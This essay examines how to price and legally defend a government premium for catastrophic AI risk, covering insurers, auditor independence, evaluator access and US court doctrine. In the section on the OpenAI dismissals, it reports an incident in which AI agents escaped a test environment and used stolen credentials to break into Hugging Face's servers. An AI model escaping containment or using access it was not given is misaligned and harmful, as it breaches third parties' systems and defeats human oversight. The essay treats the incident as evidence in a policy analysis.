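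Weil would make developers buy liability insurance and let the insurers judge the risk. An insurer that charges too little loses money on claims. His model is car insurance, where insurers pay for the harm that drivers cause and therefore fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety to rate cars. Supporters of private verifiers point instead to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical products. Weil replies that this example favours insurance, because fire insurers, who paid for buildings that burned down, backed the laboratory's creation in 1894. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, but Weil thinks this still works because their customers don't want dangerous products. Much of the harm from AI would fall on third parties, so customers would press developers less for an honest assessment.

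But insurers also compete for customers, and Weil himself notes that those who charge too much lose them. If the annual risk of a catastrophe is 0.1%, an insurer that charges half the right price wins the business and has a 99% chance of going ten years without one. The managers who set the price may have retired by the time anyone learns it was too low.

Weil concedes that competition won't price extreme risks correctly, because a catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer before it had paid for most of the damage. Suppose an insurer covers the first $1 billion of the loss in the worked case and the government covers the other $49 billion. If the insurer treats a 1% risk as 0.1%, its mistake costs it an average of $9 million a year and the government $441 million. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones and keep public oversight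 of the extreme risks. He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security for models, mostly reduce the risk of catastrophe too. If so, an insurer's prices could help an agency tell careful developers from careless ones, though they would be of little use in setting the base premium.

Having capital at stake does not always make insurers want accurate estimates. American life insurers must hold more capital against bonds with worse ratings. When regulators proposed in 2017 to make these requirements more precise, the insurers facing the largest increases turned to private ratings, which only the investor who pays for them can see. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, found that privately rated bonds defaulted more often than publicly rated ones in the same category. The difference was equivalent to one notch on the rating scale, or three notches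 for investment-grade bonds. Critics of the issuer-pays model have long wanted investors to pay for ratings, but these investors benefited from flattering ratings because they reduced the capital they had to hold.

Columbia Business School's *Inflated 'Private' Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) describes a second study that also found private ratings to be inflated. In *Private Credit*, the rating agency KBRA disputes that study's interpretation of the evidence. An insurer covering AI risk would be similarly tempted to favour low estimates if its required capital depended on a modelled probability. The safest party to pay for the estimate is therefore one that gains nothing if it is low.

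### Access, and the dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs access to the company. Kalkar and colleagues write that developers have restricted what outside evaluators can see and given them very little time to work. In September 2026, under public pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. That would give evaluators more information, but those who work among a developer's staff every day may come to see the risks as the staff do, and the company can usually ask them to leave.

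Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in the nonprofit evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

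*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives both accounts. OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Their letter says that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before he shared it, and that the three feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

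The public evidence does not settle which account is right, and nothing in it suggests that METR softened its report. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, an evaluator could lose information, because employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to tell outsiders less. A pricing agency should therefore have a legal right to interview staff, and the law should protect what they tell it, so that employees don't have to guess what the company will tolerate.

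### Choosing among the remedies

| Remedy | Route it mainly closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Appointment | Other business between auditor and developer |
| Pooled fees | Payment | Lobbying of whoever runs the pool |
| Cooling-off periods | Next job | Hiring of former developer staff by the price setter |
| Published dissents | Shared outlook, in part | Assumptions that nobody on the panel questions |
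| Liability for gross underestimates | Payment, in part | Losses too large for the price setter to pay |

Random assignment and pooled fees have the best evidence, and an agency should use them together. Kalkar and colleagues likewise want to separate who pays for an evaluation from who carries it out. The agency should fix the fee in advance, because auditors paid a percentage of the premium would earn more by exaggerating the risk. It should also limit what else auditors can sell to developers, because an auditor could otherwise make up for a strict audit policy with a profitable consulting contract, or lose one after a bad report.

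*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends such limits, along with public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the developer. These rules are sensible, but a long cooling-off period is a problem in a field this small. An expert who could not work for any developer for two years after leaving the agency might never join it, and the agency would then have to hire people who know less. Higher pay, which the premiums could fund, would help.

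Published dissents would let the public see that one panellist put the risk at 1% when the rest put it at 0.1%. If the names were published too, developers could avoid hiring panellists who gave high estimates, so the agency should publish each estimate with its reasons but withhold the names. No one would dissent from a belief that the whole panel shares, so the agency would also need some panellists from other fields, such as nuclear safety or insurance.

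Liability is the weakest of the five for catastrophe estimates. Suppose an audit firm with assets of $100 million helps a developer by reporting a 0.1% annual risk as 0.01%. Even if a court took everything the firm owned after a catastrophe, the firm's expected loss would be only $100,000 a year, while the developer would save $45 million. A catastrophe also wouldn't prove the estimate wrong, since events with a probability of 0.01% sometimes happen. S&P and Moody's reached large settlements with the American government over inflated ratings issued before the 2008 financial crisis, but Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the agencies became more willing to downgrade when it would cost their clients money. Liability would work better for false statements of fact, such as leaving failed tests out of a report, because a court could establish those without waiting for a catastrophe.

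## How courts would review a premium built on a risk estimate

A developer that failed to get a lower estimate from the price setter could still challenge its premium in court. Suppose an American agency puts a developer's annual probability of a covered catastrophe at 1% and bills it $500 million. The developer's experts put the probability at 0.1%, which would make the bill $50 million. The court would review the agency's legal powers and reasoning, because no judge can find out which estimate is right. It would start with whether Congress had authorised the charge.

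### Fee, tax or neither

An agency can collect money only if a statute allows it, and a vague statute may not be enough. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that President Trump could not impose tariffs under an emergency law that lets the president "regulate" imports, partly because the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. An agency that charged frontier developers a premium under only a general power to regulate them would probably lose for the same reason.

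Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words before they conclude that Congress has delegated a decision of great economic or political importance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

A general law on user fees would also be a weak basis for the premium. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used such a law to charge cable systems 30 cents a year per subscriber, but in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court read the law as allowing only charges based on the value to the recipient. The Court distinguished a fee, which pays for a benefit that the payer gets and the public doesn't, from a tax, which pays for something that benefits everyone.

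An indemnity may be worth less than $500 million a year to a developer. A developer with $20 billion in assets can't lose more than that to its victims, so at a 1% annual probability of catastrophe, the cover is worth roughly $200 million a year to it. The other $300 million looks more like a tax, because it pays for the protection of victims and taxpayers.

The distinction between a fee and a tax matters much less if Congress writes a statute for this premium. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), a pipeline company objected that Congress had let the Department of Transportation set safety fees that were really taxes. The justices unanimously held that the limits on delegating power to an agency are the same for fees and taxes. The label could still affect when a company can sue, since it usually has to pay a tax before challenging it in court.

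In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied *Skinner* to a charge on telephone companies that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The statute sets no rate or cap, and the FCC had set the charge at 25.2% of the companies' revenue for the first quarter of 2022. The challengers argued that Congress had given away its power to tax. The court rejected the challenge by six votes to three, using its usual test of whether Congress has supplied an "intelligible principle" that makes the policy and the limits of the agency's power clear. The statute requires the FCC to raise an amount "sufficient" for the subsidies, and the majority read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum.

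The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes under this test for delegating too much, both in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

A law that told an AI agency to charge each developer the government's expected annual loss would also set a floor and a ceiling on the charge. Those limits would be harder to check than the telephone fund's, because anyone can compare that fund's income with the subsidies it pays, whereas the expected loss in the worked case could be $5 million or $500 million. The majority in *Consumers' Research* accepted that a ceiling does not seriously constrain an agency that can make the programme whatever it wants. The developer would argue that the agency could set the tax as it liked by choosing the probability.

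The government's best reply would be to cite deposit insurance. The majority listed the charges that banks pay to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation among those a stricter rule would put in doubt. By law, the corporation must consider the probability that a bank will cause a loss and the likely size of the loss, which are the two parts of the pure premium. Banks fail often enough for the corporation to check its estimates, but an AI agency could not do the same. The AI premium statute would probably survive anyway, because the court has also upheld vaguer instructions, such as setting "just and reasonable" rates.

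The three dissenters wanted Congress to set a tax rate, or perhaps a cap. A cap of, say, $1 billion on any one premium might therefore win their votes without affecting this bill.

### Who decides what "expected loss" means

For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. The case began when a federal agency required herring boats to pay for the observers who monitored their catch, at up to about $710 a day, although the statute did not clearly authorize this requirement.

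Suppose three experts estimated the risk at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and the agency used the highest. It might argue that "expected loss" allows some caution when experts disagree. Before *Loper Bright*, a court might have accepted that reading because it was reasonable. Now the court would choose the best reading of the statute, and actuaries define an expected loss as a mean. The mean of the three estimates, 0.37%, gives a premium of $185 million, so the agency would have overcharged by $315 million.

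Congress can avoid this result by explicitly giving the agency discretion. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would then determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. Congress could, for example, require the agency to use the highest credible estimate whenever a developer withholds evidence. The agency would then have to justify calling 1% credible, but it would no longer have to defend its authority to depart from the mean. Other additions to the premium need similar authority. If the statute mentions only expected loss, the agency may not be able to charge developers for its inspectors.

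### Reasons for a number that nobody can check

Suppose instead that the agency reached 1% by a lawful method, multiplying the event tree's probabilities of 40% for Access, 25% for Attack, 50% for Breach and 20% for Scale. The court would ask whether the estimate was "arbitrary" or "capricious", the standard in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

The agency would cite *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assessed the environmental effects of new reactors, it assumed that a sealed store of nuclear waste would leak nothing. No such store existed, so there was no record to test this against. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent and said that judges should be "at their most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The commission had considered the uncertainty and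 discussed it openly, and its cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same table of effects helped to offset this optimistic one.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) further strengthened agencies' position in court. A lower court had rejected the environmental review of an 88-mile railway in Utah because it didn't sufficiently cover the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed and told judges to accept an agency's choices about the depth and scope of such a review if those choices fall within a broad zone of reasonableness. The Court reconciled this with *Loper Bright* by explaining that courts decide what a statute means but defer when an agency uses discretion that the statute gives it.

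The developer could argue that both cases differ from its own. Environmental reviews inform a decision without requiring a particular result, while a 1% estimate leads directly to a $500 million bill. The nuclear commission also had years of experience with reactors, and a new agency could not claim the same expertise in AI.

The developer would rely on *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, which the Supreme Court decided in the same month as *Baltimore Gas*. After a change of president, the government's road safety agency had repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It said the benefits had become too uncertain because carmakers planned to fit belts that drivers could detach. The court found the repeal arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone and had dismissed the benefits of automatic belts too quickly. An agency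 has to connect the evidence to its decision, and it can't justify that decision merely by reciting "substantial uncertainty".

An agency would therefore lose if it wrote only that experts disagree and that 1% seems prudent. It would have to give the evidence for each of the four steps, explain how it combined the experts' answers, and say why it rejected the developer's 0.1%. A court would also expect it to justify its choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean, because so much money depends on that choice.

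The Benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), shows that a rule can fail in court when an agency assumes a risk it should have estimated. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had evidence of leukaemia at much higher exposures and assumed that no exposure was safe. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Four justices said the agency first had to find that 10 parts per million posed a significant risk, and a fifth voted with them on other grounds.

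They did not ask for scientific certainty. They said, for example, that a reasonable person might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from breathing petrol vapour significant, and they allowed cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. By this standard, a premium could rest on thin evidence. But they allowed this caution in setting a safety limit, where the agency may err on the side of protecting workers. Under a statute that limits the premium to the expected loss, the agency may not deliberately err in either direction.

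The closest precedent may be *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), because it also concerned one company's contribution to a rare disaster. The council, a group of American financial regulators, had decided that MetLife's collapse could threaten the financial system, which exposed the insurer to stricter supervision. A federal district judge cancelled the decision. The council had said in its own guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but it had assumed the distress and asked only what would follow. It also had not estimated the losses that MetLife's collapse would cause other firms, and it had refused to consider what stricter supervision would cost MetLife.

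A premium built from an event tree does better on the first two points, since it requires both a probability and a size of loss. The agency could still lose in court if it departed from its published method without explanation. Other courts don't have to follow *MetLife*, because it is a district court's decision and the government dropped its appeal in 2018. Whether the ruling on cost applies also depends on the statute. If the law fixed the premium at the expected loss, the agency would have no reason to weigh the burden of paying it.

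A court would probably uphold a well-documented estimate of 1%, even though the developer could show that other figures were just as reasonable. The developer's best chance is to challenge one step in the estimate. If the evidence supports a Breach probability of only 20% instead of 50%, the total falls to 0.4% and the premium to $200 million. But a judge who agreed would normally send the estimate back to the agency rather than substitute 20%. The agency could then find better evidence and arrive at 1% again.

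### Does the size of the bill matter?

Courts have a separate tradition for reviewing prices. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), the commission had ordered a gas company to cut its rates by about $3.6 million a year, and the company challenged the method used to value its property. The Supreme Court held that flaws in the method did not matter if the order's overall effect was just and reasonable. The company lost because it could still cover its costs, attract capital and compensate investors for their risk.

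If Congress told the AI agency to charge a "just and reasonable" premium, the agency would cite *Hope*. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could pay either $50 million or $500 million and still raise capital easily, so *Hope* would let the agency charge either amount and would give little protection against a bad estimate. *Hope* might help a small developer with $400 million in revenue, which a $500 million bill would ruin. But that developer might be just as dangerous, and lowering its premium would shift more of its risk to taxpayers.

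*Hope* also fits an indemnity poorly. The law protects a gas company's investors from rates that are too low because the company has to serve its customers at the regulated rate, but nobody has to train a frontier model. And agencies that set rates today must still explain their decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a court would not uphold an unexplained risk estimate under *Hope*.

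### Borrowing a number from outside

The agency might have taken its 1% from an expert panel, an auditor or a prediction market, but the Constitution limits how far a government can hand its powers to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry, including their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a law that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change.

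*Consumers' Research* put the telephone fund in the second category. A private company, owned by an association of carriers, estimates the fund's costs each quarter and adds up the carriers' own revenue forecasts. The FCC can revise these figures before it sets the charge. The challengers complained that it rarely did so and merely rubber-stamped them. The Supreme Court found it sufficient that the figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". The court also rejected the lower court's theory that two lawful delegations, one to the FCC and one from the FCC to the company, could be unlawful in combination.

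An expert panel fits this model easily if it recommends 1% and the agency adopts the figure. An auditor can fit too, if the agency writes the scoring rules and the developer can appeal its score to the agency. Telephone companies can similarly ask the FCC to take a fresh look at any decision by its private administrator. A panel of rival developers' employees would be much closer to *Carter Coal* if its figure bound everyone.

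A premium based on a market price would be harder to defend in court. If the statute automatically set the premium at $50 billion times a contract's price, traders would determine what the developer pays, and some of them might be its competitors. Governments tie payments to market interest rates, which suggests that an automatic link is not always unlawful. But those markets are enormous, while a few thousand dollars might move the price of a catastrophe contract. The premium would be easier to defend if the agency could refuse to use a suspicious price.

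Agency approval answers the objection about private power, but the agency must still give reasons for the estimate. Panellists can explain why they chose 1%, and an auditor can produce test results. A market price comes with no explanation, so the agency would have to defend the market's general accuracy, using evidence that comes mostly from events far more common than catastrophes. Performance-weighted panels are also tested only on questions that aren't about catastrophes, though the problem is milder for them.

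### An agency the president can't dismiss

Congress might want to protect the agency's head from dismissal, so that a president could not pressure the agency to lower its estimate for a favoured developer. It could once have relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which let Congress forbid the president to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without a good reason. The Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The majority held that anyone who exercises the president's executive power must be removable at will, and that an agency exercises that power whenever it "executes" a law against private parties.

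Sending a developer a binding bill for $500 million would almost certainly count as exercising executive power. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025) reports that an appeals court had already upheld the president's power to fire members of the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board.

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day, the court kept Lisa Cook in office by five votes to four because the president had not given her enough notice or a proper chance to respond, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) attributes the exception to the bank's "distinct historical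 tradition". A new AI agency would have no such tradition. Placing the programme inside the Federal Reserve might not help either, because it remains unclear how much executive power the bank can exercise while its governors are protected from removal, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes.

Congress could assign the risk estimate and the premium to separate bodies. *Slaughter* leaves room for bodies that only investigate and inform, and says that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. A research body whose members are protected from at-will removal could publish a probability for each developer, and an agency under the president could set the premium.

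The estimate could not be binding, though. *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) concerned a law under which the Comptroller General, whom Congress can remove, calculated spending cuts that the president then had to order. The Supreme Court held that calculating the cuts was executive work, even though much of it was arithmetic. If the agency had to use the research body's 1%, the body's members would probably be exercising executive power and lose their protection.

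Under *State Farm*, an advisory estimate could still have legal force. If the research body published an estimate of 1% and the agency based the premium on 0.1%, the agency would have to explain why. It could not justify the lower figure in court by citing a political instruction to be lenient with the developer.

Protection for the agency's inspectors and actuaries is less certain. The Congressional Research Service says that *Slaughter* did not settle whether the president can directly dismiss "inferior officers", who work under an agency's head, and that the ruling may also affect civil servants. The next test concerns immigration judges. *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* (Wagner, 2026) reported that a full federal appeals court agreed in June 2026 to hear a challenge to dismissals that the administration based on the president's constitutional powers. *Trump's firings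 of federal officials set stage for next test* (CBS News, 2026) said an appeals court would consider the firing of two immigration judges that autumn. If the president can dismiss officials at that level for any reason, an inspector who reports poor security at a well-connected developer could be at risk too.

Congress can still control how an agency decides. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote. If a five-member board needed four votes to depart from the published estimate, it would be harder for the board to favour a developer, but also harder to raise a premium quickly after an incident. If too many seats were empty, the board could not act at all.

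If Congress protected the agency's head from removal anyway, the developer might argue that the whole bill was void, but that argument would probably fail. The Supreme Court noted in *Slaughter* that its usual remedy is to strike out the protection and leave the rest of the statute in force. Under *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), a company that wants to undo a protected official's past decision also has to show that the protection harmed it.

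### Secret data and the German bank's appeal

A developer can't easily challenge an estimate that rests partly on its rivals' confidential data. European courts have dealt with this problem in cases about the charges banks pay to the Single Resolution Board, for a fund that helps to wind up failing banks. The board multiplies a charge based on each bank's size by a risk factor between 0.8 and 1.5, so the riskiest banks can pay almost twice as much as the safest ones of the same size. Each bank's bill depends on confidential data from the others, because the board sorts banks into groups on each measure of risk by comparing them with one another, and the fund aims for a set total.

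Landesbank Baden-Württemberg, a large German bank, challenged its bill for 2017. The European Union's General Court ruled for the bank in 2020, partly because banks could not check a calculation that relied on their competitors' confidential data. In July 2021 the European Court of Justice rejected that reasoning and held that the duty to give reasons must be balanced against business secrecy. The board could therefore keep individual banks' data private if it explained the method and released what it could in summarised or anonymous form.

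The bank still won because the board had not disclosed enough even by this standard, for example about the boundaries between its groups. The court annulled the bill but left it in effect for up to six months so that the board could issue a properly explained one.

Anonymous summaries work for the board because it charges thousands of banks, but an AI agency might charge only five developers. Suppose the five have equal base premiums and the agency keeps the average adjustment at zero. A developer with a debit of 10% would know that its four rivals' adjustments added up to a credit of 10 points. With industry gossip and a few press reports, it might work out which rivals had earned credits.

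The agency could avoid most of this by pricing each developer on its own evidence. A developer's expected loss does not depend on how safe its competitors are, and the programme does not have to raise a fixed total. The agency would then lose the automatic check on generous scoring and would need another, such as having a second team rescore a sample of audits.

Classified evidence is more difficult. Suppose Breach is 50% rather than 20% because of a secret government test of the developer's model. The developer would owe an extra $300 million a year because of a document it can't read. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the president had ordered a company to sell wind farm projects near a naval site. A federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. An AI agency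 would be wise to go further and let developers' lawyers with security clearance see the test results. Otherwise the developer couldn't point out a mistake, such as a test of the wrong version of its model.

### What a defensible premium costs

A statute and a careful record can deal with most of these challenges in advance, but these precautions make the premium slower to set or less accurate.

| Feature | Challenge it answers | Cost |
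|---|---|---|
| An express power to charge the expected loss | No authority, or too much discretion | The agency can't add anything the statute leaves out |
| An express loading for withheld evidence | Charging more than the expected loss | Some safe but secretive developers pay too much |
| A cap on each premium | Unlimited power to tax | The riskiest developers may pay too little |
| A method published before any bill | Unexplained changes of approach | The method lags behind new kinds of model |
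| A written answer to the developer's evidence | Ignoring part of the problem | Each bill takes weeks or months longer |
| Agency approval of outside estimates | Private price-setting | Political pressure has a way in |
| Pricing on the developer's own evidence | Reliance on rivals' secrets | Scores can drift upwards |

The cost of the cap depends on how high Congress sets it. A $1 billion cap would not affect a $500 million premium, but a $300 million cap would make taxpayers cover $200 million of the expected loss each year.

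The lag in the method is easier to reduce. The agency could set the structure of the event tree and the pooling rule by regulation, after public comment, and update only the probabilities when a developer releases a model. It would not have to defend the whole method with each bill, and a developer would know in advance which evidence could lower its premium. A new kind of catastrophe would still require a new regulation, so the statute should allow a temporary charge until that regulation takes effect.

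Congress should also require developers to pay while they sue. *Consumers' Research* concerned a charge that the FCC proposed in December 2021, and the Supreme Court decided the case in June 2025. By then the challengers had paid, and the Court thought a refund might be impossible. It heard the case anyway because the charge lasted only three months, too short for a lawsuit to finish, and was likely to recur. If a dispute over the $500 million premium took as long, about $1.6 billion would depend on the result. A developer that could withhold that money until the case ended would have a reason to sue over every bill. The disputed part could go into an interest-bearing account and be refunded if the developer wins.

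Even with these precautions, premiums are more likely to be challenged for being too high than for being too low. A developer that thinks its premium is too high can clearly sue. If the premium is too low, taxpayers lose, and American courts rarely let someone sue merely as a taxpayer. A rival developer might be able to sue, but it may not want to invite scrutiny of its own premium. An agency that wants to stay out of court will therefore tend to choose low estimates. If it believes the risk is 1% but charges for 0.5% because the lower figure is easier to defend, the developer saves $250 million a year and a court is unlikely to review the decision. Congress could give an inspector general or a public advocate the right to challenge low premiums, although *Slaughter* suggests that the president could dismiss that official if the job included the power to sue.
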